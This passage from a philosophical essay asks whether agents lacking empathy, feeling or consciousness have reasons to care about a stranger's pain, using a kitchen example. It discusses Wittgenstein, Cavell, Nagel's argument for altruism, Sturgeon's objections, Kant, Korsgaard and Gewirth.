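An agent that does start from its own case still faces Malcolm's objection, which goes back to Wittgenstein. In section 302 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein argues that it is hard to model someone else's pain on my own, because I feel mine and don't feel theirs. I can easily imagine the pain in my hand moving to my arm, but that is still a pain of mine. If I imagine it moving to a stranger's hand, I may only be imagining that *I* feel pain there.

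Saying that another person in pain has the same thing I have often had doesn't explain what it means for her to have it. Wittgenstein compares this explanation to saying that anyone who understands "It's five o'clock here" must also understand "It's five o'clock on the sun". The time of day depends on the sun's position in the sky, so the words have no clear use on the sun itself until someone gives them one. Learning that I have kidneys doesn't tempt me to think that being a kidney involves being mine, but I may be tempted to think this about pain because every pain I have ever noticed was one I felt.

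A related argument, known as the private language argument, questions whether I could even name my own sensation in this way. Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation, which has no outward signs. He tries to give "S" its meaning by concentrating on the sensation. When he writes it again a week later, he cannot tell whether he is using it correctly or only thinks he is. Wittgenstein says that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which means that we cannot talk about being right here. One objection is that the diarist's memory could be accurate even if he had no means of checking it, and philosophers still disagree about whether the argument works. Christine Korsgaard later used it in a theory of reasons.

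Wittgenstein suggests that children learn to talk about pain when they hurt themselves and cry, and adults teach them first exclamations and then sentences to use in place of crying. The word is tied from the beginning to something that others can see. The philosopher P. F. Strawson similarly argued that I can ascribe experiences to myself only if I am also prepared to ascribe them to other people. If they are right, "pain" never meant only my pain.

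A non-empathic agent that grew up among people would have learned the word "pain" in the same way, so it would have no special difficulty thinking that the stranger is in pain. But having a concept that could apply to others doesn't prove that it does, just as understanding the word "dragon" doesn't prove that dragons exist.

### Whether inference fails or is seldom needed

Zahavi gives two arguments that inference alone couldn't explain how we understand other minds. First, if behaviour had no more psychological meaning than falling snow, we would have no motive to look for a psychological explanation of it. Second, we would be reasoning in a circle, inferring a person's mental state from their behaviour and then using that mental state to interpret the behaviour.

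Neither argument seems decisive. Astronomers who saw a star wobble had good reason to look for a hidden planet, even though a wobble does not resemble a planet. The stranger's behaviour gives an observer more to explain than snow does, since she drops the pan, cools her hand and will probably use a cloth next time. As for the circle, a detective may suspect the gardener because of muddy footprints and then understand the footprints better because she suspects the gardener. This is a problem only if nothing else could count against her theory.

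Learning the word "pain" from its public use doesn't rule out inference either. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor argued in 1965 that children don't learn about mental states by introspection, and that part of what they learn is how to explain people's behaviour by what those people think and feel.

Zahavi is probably right that we start asking what someone feels only once we are convinced that she can feel. But we can infer little from that order about what justifies the answers. People trusted floors to hold them long before anyone could explain why floors do. The certainty that impressed Gurwitsch could likewise be a habit, which may or may not be well founded.

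John McDowell offers a stronger reason to think that perception provides something inference can't. Suppose one onlooker watches the stranger, who is in pain, and another watches her unfeeling duplicate. If they had only evidence of behaviour, their evidence would be the same, but McDowell argues that it differs. The first onlooker sees someone expressing pain, and the second sees what merely appears to be an expression of pain. The first could not see what she does if the stranger were not in pain, so she can know that the stranger is in pain even though perception sometimes misleads people.

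This may well be the right account of what knowledge is. It is less helpful to an agent in doubt, because both onlookers would say they were watching a person in pain, and neither could tell from the scene which of them was right. Dretske didn't claim to answer such doubts. He thought we can perceive what others feel, but that we only presuppose, and do not know, that they are beings who feel anything.

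Perception and inference may also be less opposed than they seem in this debate. Roelofs, in *Amodal Mind-Perception*, compares seeing an emotion to seeing a coffee cup. I see only the front of the cup, but I am aware of it as having a back. In the same way, I can hear sadness in someone's voice while being aware that the sadness is hidden from me, although I can't bring it into view as I can the back of the cup by turning it. Unconscious processes shape what I perceive in both cases, and Roelofs suggests that these could draw on the same analogies and explanatory successes that inferentialists cite. An agent that at first had to work out from a wince that someone was in pain might, with practice, come to see the pain, much as the wine drinker learned to taste.

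A conscious patient may be too paralyzed to move her face. Her doctors then have no expression to perceive, so they have to infer from brain recordings that she is conscious. They lack the normal ground for believing it, but it would be strange to say that they have no good ground, or that they may treat her as less real than the patient in the next bed. The same goes for an agent that has to infer everyone's feelings.

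The phenomenologists' account does exclude the non-conscious agent. Zahavi says that phenomenologists generally accept that experience of oneself is a precondition for experiencing others, though not the model for it. The affectless agent meets this condition, and Merleau-Ponty says that he himself perceives another's anger "without recourse to any 'inner' experience of suffering or anger". The non-conscious agent has no experience, so it can't experience anyone else. It could still meet Dretske's requirement if it reliably detected pain.

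### Knowing that she is in pain and acknowledging it

Wittgenstein wrote, "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul", and added that he was not of the *opinion* that the man had a soul. He seems to have meant by "attitude" a whole way of treating someone, such as meeting his eye or lowering one's voice when he is upset. People who do this aren't usually acting on a theory.

The American philosopher Stanley Cavell developed this idea in his 1969 essay *Knowing and Acknowledging*. A man who arrives an hour late may know that he is late without acknowledging it. To acknowledge it, he has to do or reveal something, for example by apologizing. Cavell thought that another person's pain makes a similar claim on us. If someone knows about the pain and walks past, his failure is the presence of something in him, such as callousness or exhaustion, rather than a lack of information.

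Cavell described acknowledging as an interpretation of knowing, not a leap of faith that replaces it. *Passing Judgment, Conceding Perfection* quotes him: "I do not propose the idea of acknowledging as an alternative to knowing". In *Zhenzhi and Acknowledgment in Wang Yangming and Stanley Cavell*, Day reads Cavell as holding that knowing another's pain *requires* acknowledging it, and compares this with the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming's doctrine that real knowing and acting are one. On this reading, an agent that ignored the stranger's burn wouldn't really know that she was in pain. That is hard to accept as a claim about ordinary knowledge, since a torturer who ignores his victim's pleas relies on knowing how much he is hurting her.

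A related and more plausible claim is that acquiring knowledge about a person can be a way of avoiding her. *I Want to Know More About You* (2018) takes this idea from Cavell and applies it to Roman Polanski's film *Chinatown* to examine whether too consuming a desire to know another person can prevent us from acknowledging her. An agent that responded to the burn by refining its estimate of the stranger's pain from 88% to 93%, but never fetched the ice, would be making this mistake.

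An agent without empathy might acknowledge a cook's pain by acting on its estimate that she is hurting, even though it feels nothing. Fetching ice for her would not be enough, because an agent that just wanted its dinner would do the same. Its reason for fetching the ice would have to be that she is hurting. Suppose a nurse at the end of a twelve-hour shift no longer feels anything when patients cry out. She still asks a patient where it hurts, believes his answer, apologizes before moving his leg and goes to find the doctor. It seems wrong to say that she has failed to acknowledge his pain. If that is right, acknowledging pain doesn't require sharing the other person's feeling in the moment.

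Cavell might not have been fully satisfied, since he described suffering as a claim on our *sympathy*. He also thought acknowledgement goes both ways. I have to express my own states so that others can acknowledge them, and he suspected that the sceptic's worry about knowing other people disguises a fear of not being understood. The nurse has a life of her own that her patients could acknowledge. An affectless agent has no suffering to express, and a non-conscious agent has no experience at all, so their relations with the stranger would be lopsided, though the stranger's pain would be no less worth responding to.

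### Whether recognizing someone is already ethical

Three twentieth-century philosophers went further than Cavell and treated recognizing another person's reality as a moral achievement in itself. The French philosopher Simone Weil wrote in 1942 that loving one's neighbour means being able to ask him "What are you going through?" She thought this required setting one's own concerns aside to pay attention to him, and that warmth of heart and pity weren't enough.

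The British novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch took up Weil's idea of attention. In 1959 she wrote, "Love is the extremely difficult realisation that something other than oneself is real". In a later example, a mother behaves impeccably towards her son's wife but thinks her vulgar and childish. The mother suspects that she herself is prejudiced and perhaps jealous, looks again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch thought the mother had done moral work even though her outward behaviour never changed.

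Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who had studied with Husserl, held that to meet another person's face is to meet a demand, above all the demand not to kill. He thought the other person is always more than my idea of them ("the absence of the other is exactly his presence as other"), so my relation to them is ethical before it is a matter of knowledge.

These philosophers may have built concern into the word "recognize". If recognizing the stranger's reality includes caring about her, nobody can recognize it and remain indifferent, but only because of their definition of the word. The agent in the kitchen could reply that it merely *knows* she is real and in pain, and ask why it should recognize her as well. In the ordinary sense of "recognize", it is clearly possible to recognize her reality and remain indifferent. Scheler allowed that an observer could see a child's distress and be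 unmoved, and pointed out that a cruel person cannot enjoy the pain he causes without being aware of it.

Murdoch can also be read as making a claim about human psychology, which doesn't have to rest on a definition. On this reading, self-centred people misperceive others, and seeing them accurately takes moral effort. The mother got her daughter-in-law wrong because she was jealous. Anyone who wants to understand other people therefore has a reason to attend to them less selfishly. But this argument has little force against an agent that already understands them. An affectless agent might even find accuracy easier than the mother did, since it has no jealousy to overcome, and still not care about what it saw.

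Levinas could deny that he needs an argument from facts to concern, since he thinks that encountering another person already places a demand on us. But he accepted that people can ignore the demand and kill. So if the agent looks at the stranger's face and perceives no demand, Levinas has to hold that the demand applies to the agent anyway. That is a claim about an external reason, one that holds whatever the agent cares about, and an agent that doesn't feel the demand would need some further argument to accept the claim.

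## Nagel's argument that ignoring others' interests is a form of solipsism

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that anyone who fully accepts that other people are real is committed to treating their interests as reasons to act, whatever she feels about them.

By "altruism" Nagel meant any act that someone does merely because she believes it will benefit another person or spare him harm, as Adrian Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. It doesn't have to involve heroic self-sacrifice. Nagel's examples include telling someone that he has a flat tyre or a wasp on his hamburger. Telling the stranger in the kitchen that the pan is hot would also count. An agent without affective empathy can believe that a warning would spare the stranger a burn, and Nagel claims that this belief is enough to give the agent a reason to speak.

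### Reasons for one person and reasons for anyone

The argument depends on the difference between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. Nagel called them "subjective" and "objective" in 1970, and later adopted Derek Parfit's terms. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) calls a reason agent-relative if its general form has to refer to the person who has it, and agent-neutral otherwise.

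Let $R(x, p)$ mean that person $x$ has a reason to promote $p$. Two principles about pain would then be:

$$\text{Agent-relative: for every } x,\quad R(x,\ \text{the relief of } x\text{'s pain})$$

$$\text{Agent-neutral: for every } x \text{ and } y,\quad R(x,\ \text{the relief of } y\text{'s pain})$$

The agent-relative principle gives the agent a reason to cool its own hand and the stranger a reason to cool hers, but gives neither a reason to help the other. The agent-neutral principle gives each a reason to relieve both burns.

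Both principles apply to everyone, so an egoist, who thinks each person has reason to pursue only their own interests, isn't claiming any special status. If something would benefit Jones and harm Smith, the egoist thinks Jones has a reason to want it and Smith has the same sort of reason to want to prevent it. The egoist can therefore generalize their view to everyone and remain an egoist, so Nagel needed a stronger argument.

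Agent-relative reasons can be unselfish. A mother's reason to help *her own* child refers back to her, and so does a man's reason to keep *his own* promises. In 1970 Nagel held that such reasons were legitimate only if they derived from agent-neutral ones. For example, the mother might have a special reason to look after her child because children in general do better when each has someone looking after them.

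### From one's own burn to someone else's

Suppose a non-empathic agent picks up the hot pan and burns its own hand. Nagel's argument would then go as follows:

1. The agent judges, "I have a reason to cool my hand." In doing so it accepts a justification for cooling the hand, which Nagel calls the judgement's motivational content. Something may still stop the agent from acting, but the judgement isn't a mere report like "I am standing by the sink".
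2. The agent believes that it is one person among others who are equally real. It must therefore be able to think about its situation impersonally, as a situation that some person is in, and to judge of that person exactly what it judged of itself.
3. Suppose the reason is agent-relative, so that the agent has a reason to cool the hand because the hand is its own. Stated impersonally, the judgement becomes "That person has a reason to cool that person's hand." Anyone can believe this without accepting a justification for doing or wanting anything. The agent gets its justification back only by adding "and I am that person".
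4. The agent therefore accepts a justification when it thinks of itself as "I" and loses it when it thinks of itself as someone. Nagel calls this split "dissociation". He thinks it amounts to practical solipsism, because the agent treats its own case as containing something that no other person's case could contain.
5. The agent can avoid the split if its reason is agent-neutral, so that it has a reason to cool the hand because *someone* is in pain. It can then think about the burn impersonally and still accept a justification for wanting the pain to stop. But the stranger is someone too, so the agent has the same reason to help when the burned hand is hers.

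Nagel had already made a similar argument about time. An agent with a burned hand knows that changing the dressing tomorrow will hurt, so it buys painkillers today. If it saw no reason to do this until the pain began, it would be treating the present as the only real time. Nagel thought that ignoring someone else's pain was the same kind of mistake. But an egoist can accept the argument about time and still reject the one about people, because the agent who buys the painkillers is also the one who benefits from them.

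Parents use a simpler version of the argument when they ask children, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains what Nagel thought this question shows. Suppose the stranger had watched the agent reach for the hot pan and said nothing. The agent would resent her silence as well as dislike it, and to resent it is to think she had a reason to speak. The agent was only some person to her, so her reason can't depend on who the agent is. So the agent must accept that it has the same reason to warn her when she reaches for the pan.

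This may persuade an agent that feels resentment. But an egoist could dislike her silence as it would dislike bad weather, without thinking that she had a reason to speak. It could even threaten her to make her speak next time. Nagel's more abstract argument matters because it was meant to persuade this agent too.

### Sturgeon's objections

It is unclear whether losing the justification amounts to solipsism. In the chapter *Nagel's Internalism*, Piper imagines fervently believing that someone ought to clean up the rubbish in the neighbourhood, but feeling no inclination to do it until she adds "that someone is me". She doesn't seem to doubt that her neighbours exist. Piper suggests that in this case she may simply hold a form of externalism, the view that someone can judge that there is a reason to act without being moved by it. She also points out that accepting a justification is a psychological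 event, which the content of a judgement can't compel, however rational the judgement is.

The most damaging criticism came from Nicholas Sturgeon's *Altruism, Solipsism, and the Objectivity of Reasons* (1974). As Thomas recounts it, Sturgeon reconstructed Nagel's argument as follows. Someone who accepts agent-relative reasons will make impersonal judgements that lack the motivational content of her judgements about herself. Nagel infers that she must believe there are truths about herself that nobody could state impersonally, and from this that she is a solipsist. Sturgeon rejected these inferences and argued that Nagel's own assumptions would put him in the same position as her.

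Sturgeon gives the example of a baseball player on first base who believes that the runner on first has a reason to try to steal second. This belief is impersonal and the reason is agent-relative, but the belief can still move him because he knows he is the runner. Nagel can deny that the belief has motivational content only if taking up the impersonal standpoint means setting aside the knowledge of who one is.

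But this requirement is also a problem for agent-neutral reasons. According to Sturgeon, Nagel has to assume that a judgement motivates someone only if he recognizes it as a judgement that *he* has a reason, or can derive such a judgement from it. Suppose the agent in the kitchen thinks, "Everyone has a reason to relieve that woman's pain." To be moved by this thought, it has to conclude "so I do", but the impersonal standpoint doesn't let it think of itself as "I". If so, no impersonal judgement can have motivational content, and the altruist would be as much a solipsist as the egoist by Nagel's own test.

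Nagel's later work suggests a partial reply. He says that judging something to have agent-neutral value gives anyone a reason to want it to happen, including someone who views the world from no particular person's position. That seems possible, since people can want a drought on another continent to end without thinking about who they themselves are. If so, Sturgeon's assumption about motivation is too strict, and agent-neutral reasons can still hold from the impersonal standpoint.

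Even so, someone who accepts agent-relative reasons need not be a solipsist. Suppose a spectator at a chess match sees that White has a reason to attack and Black has a reason to defend, but doesn't mind who wins. If she then sits down to play as White, she gains a reason to want White to win. That reason disappears when she takes the spectator's point of view and returns when she remembers which side she is playing. She never suspects that Black is less real than White. An egoist can say that in life, too, everyone is equally real and has reasons, but each person's reasons are about themselves.

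I don't see how the 1970 argument can answer this egoist. Agent-relative reasons lose their motivational content from the impersonal standpoint, but that is just what it means for them to be agent-relative. Calling this loss a failure to see others as real assumes that real people's interests must give everyone reasons, which is what Nagel set out to prove. Powell goes further in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* and claims that any argument of this kind must fail. But the philosopher Michael Ridge, whom Thomas quotes, thinks Nagel may have given up an ingenious argument too soon.

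### Nagel's retreat to pain

Nagel weakened his position in stages. In a postscript he later added to the book, and which Korsgaard quotes, he said his argument showed only that an agent-neutral reason corresponds to every agent-relative one, and that the agent-relative reason might still have some force of its own. Suppose the agent and a stranger have equally bad burns and there is only enough ice for one of them. On Nagel's original view, the agent has no more reason to keep the ice than to give it to the stranger, unless keeping it would be better from an impersonal point of view. On the postscript's view, the agent has an agent-neutral reason to relieve each burn and may have an additional reason to relieve its own.

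By the time of the Tanner lectures, Nagel had also stopped claiming that every agent-relative reason has an agent-neutral counterpart. He still thought that a person's pain gives everyone a reason to want it relieved. He imagines people in hospital with severe burns after a fire. One patient understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But this patient asks how his neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller. Nagel calls the question "crazy" and answers that pain is awful, and that the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the patient's own.

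Nagel adds that it would be peculiar if pain were bad only for the person who feels it, because I would then have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache, but there would be no reason for me to *have* one. An egoist may find this less peculiar, since a chess player has a reason to try to win even if there is no reason why she, rather than her opponent, should win.

Nagel presents these considerations as grounds for a judgement rather than a proof. He still compares belief in objective values to the rejection of solipsism, but he now grants that someone can deny that pain is bad for everyone without contradicting himself. He doesn't find the denial credible, however, and he thinks the burden of proof falls on anyone who says that an acute burn, which nobody has to learn to hate, matters only to the person who has it.

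Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, replies that the equal awfulness of two pains doesn't make them bad for everyone unless awfulness is itself agent-neutral. This seems logically correct. Two children may love their mothers equally without either having a reason to love the other's mother. Likewise, an egoist can agree that his neighbour's burn is as awful for the neighbour as his own is for him.

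Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examines several ways of defending Nagel's claim about pain and concludes that all but one "fail utterly". The exception is an appeal to introspection. When I burn my hand, I seem to have a reason to end the pain because of how it feels, not because it is mine. If that impression is accurate, I have the same kind of reason to end anyone else's pain that feels the same way.

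This is a better argument than the one about solipsism, and a non-empathic agent could use it, because it requires the agent to think only about its own pain. But the impression could be misleading. Someone who looks out of the window and says "It's raining" means that it is raining *here*, but she leaves out the place because she is never in doubt about it. All the pains I have ever felt were mine, so I might similarly fail to notice that a pain that seems simply bad is really bad *for me*. Rachels claims only that introspection provides some grounds for rejecting egoism, and this seems about right.

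### Projects that give reasons only to their owners

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel treats personal projects differently from pain. In his example, as Korsgaard describes it, someone's desire to climb Kilimanjaro may give him a good reason to make the climb, but it doesn't give other people a reason to help him. Korsgaard believes Nagel was influenced by criticisms of utilitarianism, especially Bernard Williams's objection that a theory made up entirely of impersonal reasons leaves people too little room to live their own lives.

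Nagel had drawn the same distinction in the Tanner lectures, using the example of someone who longs to play all the Beethoven piano sonatas by heart. Roughly, we adopt our ambitions but not our aversion to pain. I can recognize that a headache is bad without knowing anything about the values of the person who has it. But to accept the pianist's reasons for practising as reasons for me, I would have to share her ambition. Others have a small reason to care if she fails, because her disappointment is unpleasant, and they have a reason to care whether she has the freedom and means to lead her own life. Neither reason is nearly as strong as her own reason to practise.

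Nagel considers another group of agent-relative reasons, which limit what we may do to people even for a good cause. He imagines a driver whose passengers are badly hurt in a crash. The driver finds an isolated house, where a frightened grandmother locks herself in the bathroom, and he can't find her car keys. Twisting her grandchild's arm might make her say where they are. This would be a smaller evil than leaving the passengers without a doctor, so if all reasons were agent-neutral, the driver should obviously do it. Nagel thinks it is a serious dilemma, because the driver seems to have a special reason not to hurt the child *himself*. He isn't certain that such reasons exist.

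An agent that accepted Nagel's later view would still have a reason to fetch ice for a stranger in pain, but much less reason to care whether she became a pianist. This is a more believable account of what people owe to strangers, but it makes the original charge of solipsism harder to sustain. Someone who is indifferent to the stranger's dearest ambition isn't treating her as unreal, even though her ambition is as real as her pain. So if it is a mistake to be indifferent to her pain, that must be because of something about pain, not just because she is real.

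### An observer who becomes someone

In 2026, William Thomas, an undergraduate at Trinity College, Cambridge, tried to revive the broader argument in a paper in *Dianoia*, Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal. He agrees that Sturgeon's criticism was decisive against Nagel's version. His own version avoids claims about motivation and focuses on what an agent learns when it learns who it is.

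Thomas imagines an impersonal observer that knows every fact about the world, including what each person's experience is like, and controls everyone's actions. It would have no reason to make person A put his own interests above person B's, since it knows that B's experiences are just as real. It would still have A do many things for himself, such as eating, but only because that is more efficient. A's thought that his happiness matters more "because it's mine" wouldn't persuade the observer, which knows that B thinks the same about his own happiness.

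Now suppose the observer jumps into A's mind and finds that it is A and not B. Thomas argues that it has learned nothing, because it already knew that A has the experience of being A, and "now I experience being A" only repeats this. The jump seems to reveal a new reason to favour A because we imagine a single "you", which doesn't exist, moving from the observer into A. If the observer learns no new fact, it can't gain a new reason to favour A on the grounds that A's experiences are "mine". A solipsist would at least have a factual basis for favouring himself, because he thinks that nobody else has experiences. Thomas concludes that anyone who rejects solipsism has to give up self-interested reasons as well.

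### Knowing which person one is

Two papers from 1979 suggest that learning "I am A" is a real discovery. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the American philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually Perry realized that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he had lacked the belief "*I* am making a mess". When he acquired it, he stopped following the trail and rearranged the sack. Perry argued that no name or description could replace "I" in this explanation, because he might not have realized that it applied to him.

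The philosopher David Lewis gave a more extreme case in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. Two gods know every truth about what their world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis thought it possible that neither god knows which of the two he is. If he is right, someone can know all the impersonal facts and still have something to learn.

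Thomas could explain away his observer's apparent discovery as a trick of the imagination, but this doesn't work for Lewis's gods, because they never move from one mind to another. Each god may know that both have a sense of self without knowing which god he is. So the claim that "I am A" carries no information looks false, or at least needs much more defence. Even Nagel lists "oneself" among the things that are hard to fit into a world described from no point of view.

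This doesn't yet show that the egoist is right. Suppose the agent is watching the kitchen on a security screen and sees a hand reaching for a hot pan. When it realizes the hand is its own, it pulls the hand back. The discovery clearly matters, but perhaps only because it tells the agent which hand it can move. Thomas accepts that agents need to know what they are able to do. Even a completely impartial lifeguard has to know that *he* is the one nearest the drowning child, and learning this gives him no reason to favour himself.

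Knowing who one is can matter even when one can't act on it. Suppose two patients in a ward both know that one of them will have a painful, unavoidable procedure that afternoon. A nurse tells one of them, "It's you." The patient's options haven't changed, but she now dreads the afternoon in a way she didn't when it might have been the other patient. Most people would think she has good reason to. Thomas would presumably reply that her dread is natural but doesn't show that her pain matters more than the other patient's would have. Perry and Lewis can't settle that disagreement, because they show that "it's mine" is something a person can learn, but not whether it is a reason.

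Thomas's argument has another gap, which he comes close to acknowledging. He says that his observer treats everyone's interests equally because it has no reason to do otherwise, not because it has a reason to promote them. But an observer with no reason to favour anyone could treat people equally by helping none of them. If the agent's only reason to cool its own hand was that the hand was its own, and Thomas removes that reason, the agent may have no reason to cool any hand. To have a reason to help the stranger, it would need to accept that pain is bad whoever has it. Nagel defended that claim in 1979, but nothing about self-location establishes it.

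### What the agent has to start with

Nagel's original argument works only on an agent that can think of itself as one person among others and that believes it has some reasons of its own. An agent that pulled its hand off a hot pan without judging that it had a reason to would have no judgment to generalize to others. Korsgaard quotes Nagel's remark that if cockroaches can't think about what they should do, "there is nothing they should do". An agent could also think about reasons and consistently conclude that nobody, itself included, has any reason to avoid pain. Nagel can only ask such an agent to imagine someone about to put his hand on a hot stove and see whether it can really believe that he has no reason to stop.

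The non-empathic agent meets both conditions. It hates being burned, treats this as a reason to be careful, and can recognize that it is one of many people who hate being burned. It doesn't have to share the stranger's pain to ask whether her pain also gives it a reason to act.

The affectless agent can think of itself as one among others, but it has no pain of its own to generalize from. It may have aims, such as finishing a crossword, if having aims doesn't require feeling. Nagel's 1970 argument would then commit it to caring whether other people achieve their aims, including the stranger's aim of being rid of her pain. On his later view, though, an aim that someone has adopted gives other people little reason to promote it, so the agent can't conclude from having aims of its own that it has much reason to relieve her pain. It would have to recognize from her reactions alone that her pain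 is bad. Nagel's later method allows this, since he counts how things appear to other people as evidence of what is valuable.

A non-conscious agent might also have aims and reasons, and think of itself as one agent among others. But Nagel's argument starts from the thought that others are as real as oneself, and the stranger's burn matters because she feels it. The non-conscious agent feels nothing when it picks up the pan, so however fairly it treats the two cases, its own burn gives it no example of the pain it has to care about in hers.

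## Reasons drawn from being an agent or from the nature of the self

Nagel's later argument works only if the agent accepts that pain is bad whoever has it. Immanuel Kant and his followers try to do without that premise, arguing that anything that acts for reasons must respect others that do the same. The Buddhist philosopher Śāntideva and Derek Parfit start from doubts about whether there is a self whose interests could deserve special treatment. None of these arguments requires the agent to feel anything for others.

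### Kant's cold benefactor

In the first section of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who helps people because he enjoys making them happy. Kant finds this amiable but denies that it has moral worth, since the man is doing what he likes. If grief later leaves the man unmoved by other people's troubles, but he still helps someone simply because it is his duty, Kant thinks his act has moral worth for the first time. Kant next imagines a man who is cold by temperament, bears his own sufferings patiently and perhaps expects others to do the same. Kant thinks this man could still help from duty, and that doing so would show a far higher worth than a kindly temperament does.

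The cold benefactor closely resembles the non-empathic agent, because he suffers himself and knows that others suffer, but feels little for them. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett has used studies of autism to defend Kant on this point. Kant nevertheless wrote in 1797 that we have an indirect duty to cultivate compassion, and should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons to spare our feelings.

The benefactor also has some feeling. He acts from respect for the moral law, which Kant calls a feeling, although one that reason produces. Kant thought that a human being with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead. On his account, an agent without feeling might therefore work out its duty but be unable to respond to it.

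For Kant, the cold benefactor who acts from duty also values the person he helps, because the duty is to treat that person as an end. One version of Kant's moral law, the formula of humanity, tells us to treat humanity in ourselves and others "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By "humanity" he means roughly the capacity to set ends and pursue them by reason. On Korsgaard's reading, I treat someone as a mere means if I treat her in a way she could not possibly consent to. Suppose the agent in the kitchen wonders whether the pan has cooled, and lets the stranger pick it up to find out. She can't consent to being used to test the pan, because she doesn't know that the agent is using her this way. Korsgaard adds that respecting people's humanity includes sharing their ends, at least when help is desperately needed or, like fetching ice, easy to give.

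In her 1992 Tanner lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard reconstructs an argument of Kant's that would give an indifferent agent a reason to accept the formula. The argument is that when I choose something, I treat it as good. But it is good only because I care about it, so if I take it to be important, I must take myself to be important too, as the source of its importance.

This inference isn't obviously sound, since someone can hand out swimming medals without deserving one. Korsgaard's own version adds that human beings can't act at all without some conception of who they are that gives them reasons. Each of us therefore has to value being a creature that needs such a conception, or else have no reasons. Even if that is right, it only shows that I have to value *my* humanity. An argument for helping the stranger has to show why I must then value hers too.

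### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to make that move by strict logic in *Reason and Morality* (1978). His best-known defender, Deryck Beyleveld, restates the argument in *Williams' False Dilemma* (2013). Put in the first person and slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. I act for a purpose, so I value that purpose enough to do something about it.
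2. Whatever my purposes are, I can't pursue them, or can't expect to succeed, without freedom and well-being. These include life, health, freedom from coercion and accurate information.
3. If I need something to achieve a purpose, I ought to secure it or give up the purpose. So I ought to defend my freedom and well-being, unless I am willing to lose some of my ability to act.
4. I can't defend them if other people take them away. So other people ought not to take them away against my will, which means that I have a right to them.
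5. I have this right simply because I am an agent. If I said that I had it because I was clever, I would have to admit that a stupider version of me would lack it, and step 4 doesn't allow me to admit that.
6. If being an agent is enough to give me the right, it is enough to give it to anyone. So all agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth claims that every agent must accept these rights or else misunderstand what it is to be an agent, not that he has found them in the world. They include a right to help when someone can't secure her freedom and well-being by her own efforts. On this view, the stranger's burn in the kitchen example matters mainly because an injured hand makes it harder for her to act. If she can easily reach the freezer herself, the agent may owe her nothing.

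Bernard Williams accepted the last step, but in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he objected to step 4 above, the move from needing freedom to having a right to it. His main point was that one person's reasons for doing something are not in themselves reasons for anyone else. I need my freedom, so I have a reason to resist you, but you may not need my freedom at all. He added that if wanting something badly enough gave me a right to it, I should claim a right to the success of all my projects, since I want that too. He also argued that I do not have to choose between a rule that permits you to interfere with me and a rule that forbids it. I could make no rule and hope that you leave me alone.

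An everyday case supports him. Someone who wants a job ought to make sure she is the best candidate, and she can't be if a better one applies. It doesn't follow that the better candidate ought not to apply.

Beyleveld replies that Bernard Williams has attacked the wrong argument. Gewirth's premise is that I must accept that I ought to defend my freedom simply because I am an agent, not that I want it. Beyleveld imagines two agents, Albert and Brenda, who must each defend their own freedom because they are agents. Since the reason is the same, Albert has to regard Brenda's claim as no less justified than his own. If he locks her in a cellar, he stops her from doing what he admits she ought to do, and he puts his will in place of hers as the authority over her life.

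Beyleveld considers the objection that an earthquake could also trap Brenda. Nobody would then say that she ought to do what had become impossible, so perhaps Albert can say the same when she is trapped in his cellar. Beyleveld answers that Albert can't coherently hold both that what happens to Brenda's freedom is up to her alone and that it is subject to his will.

This answer would succeed if Albert had already accepted that Brenda's authority over herself binds him, but he may have accepted only that she has as good a reason to resist him as he has to resist her. Two castaways fighting over a plank can each think this about the other without contradiction. Gewirth's logic seems able to show only that the two agents' reasons are alike. Beyleveld (1991) blamed resistance to Gewirth's argument on misunderstandings of its method, but this doubt remains even when the method is understood.

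### Whether reasons are public

Korsgaard agrees with the critics that consistency doesn't give an egoist grounds to value other people, since he can consistently grant that everyone else has reasons too. Even if consistency did require me to respect you, she says, I would owe this to myself and not to you. Similarly, if a man promises himself that he will water his neighbour's plants and then forgets, he has let himself down, but the neighbour has no grounds for complaint.

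Korsgaard argues instead that reasons were never private, by analogy with Wittgenstein's private language argument. If I say "Picture a yellow spot", you will find it hard not to, and if you picture a pink one you have made a mistake. My words have affected what you think and set a standard for it. Korsgaard thinks reasons work in the same way. If I call your name, you can keep walking, but now you are ignoring me, and you will probably feel like giving me a reason ("Sorry, I'm late"). She also describes a student who asks to see a busy teacher. They settle on three o'clock the next day. It seems natural to say that they worked this out together, but on the egoist's account each of them consulted only their own private reasons and then announced the result.

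Korsgaard expects the egoist to reply that people are just very susceptible to pressure. She then brings in Nagel's question, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" She says a listener could remain unmoved only if he heard the words as mere noise, which nobody can do with a language he knows.

But a listener can hear words as more than noise without accepting the speaker's reason as his own. A defender who overhears an opposing striker call for the ball understands why the striker's teammate should pass it, but this gives the defender a reason to block the pass. The conference paper *Social Relations and Constructivist Publicity of Reasons* similarly argues that Korsgaard shows at most that any reason *could* be shared. My hunger gives you a reason to buy me a sandwich if you are committed to keeping me fed, but the agent in the kitchen has no such commitment to the stranger.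 *Wittgenstein, Korsgaard and the Publicity of Reasons* (2015) goes further and argues that Wittgenstein's view of meaning works against Korsgaard's project.

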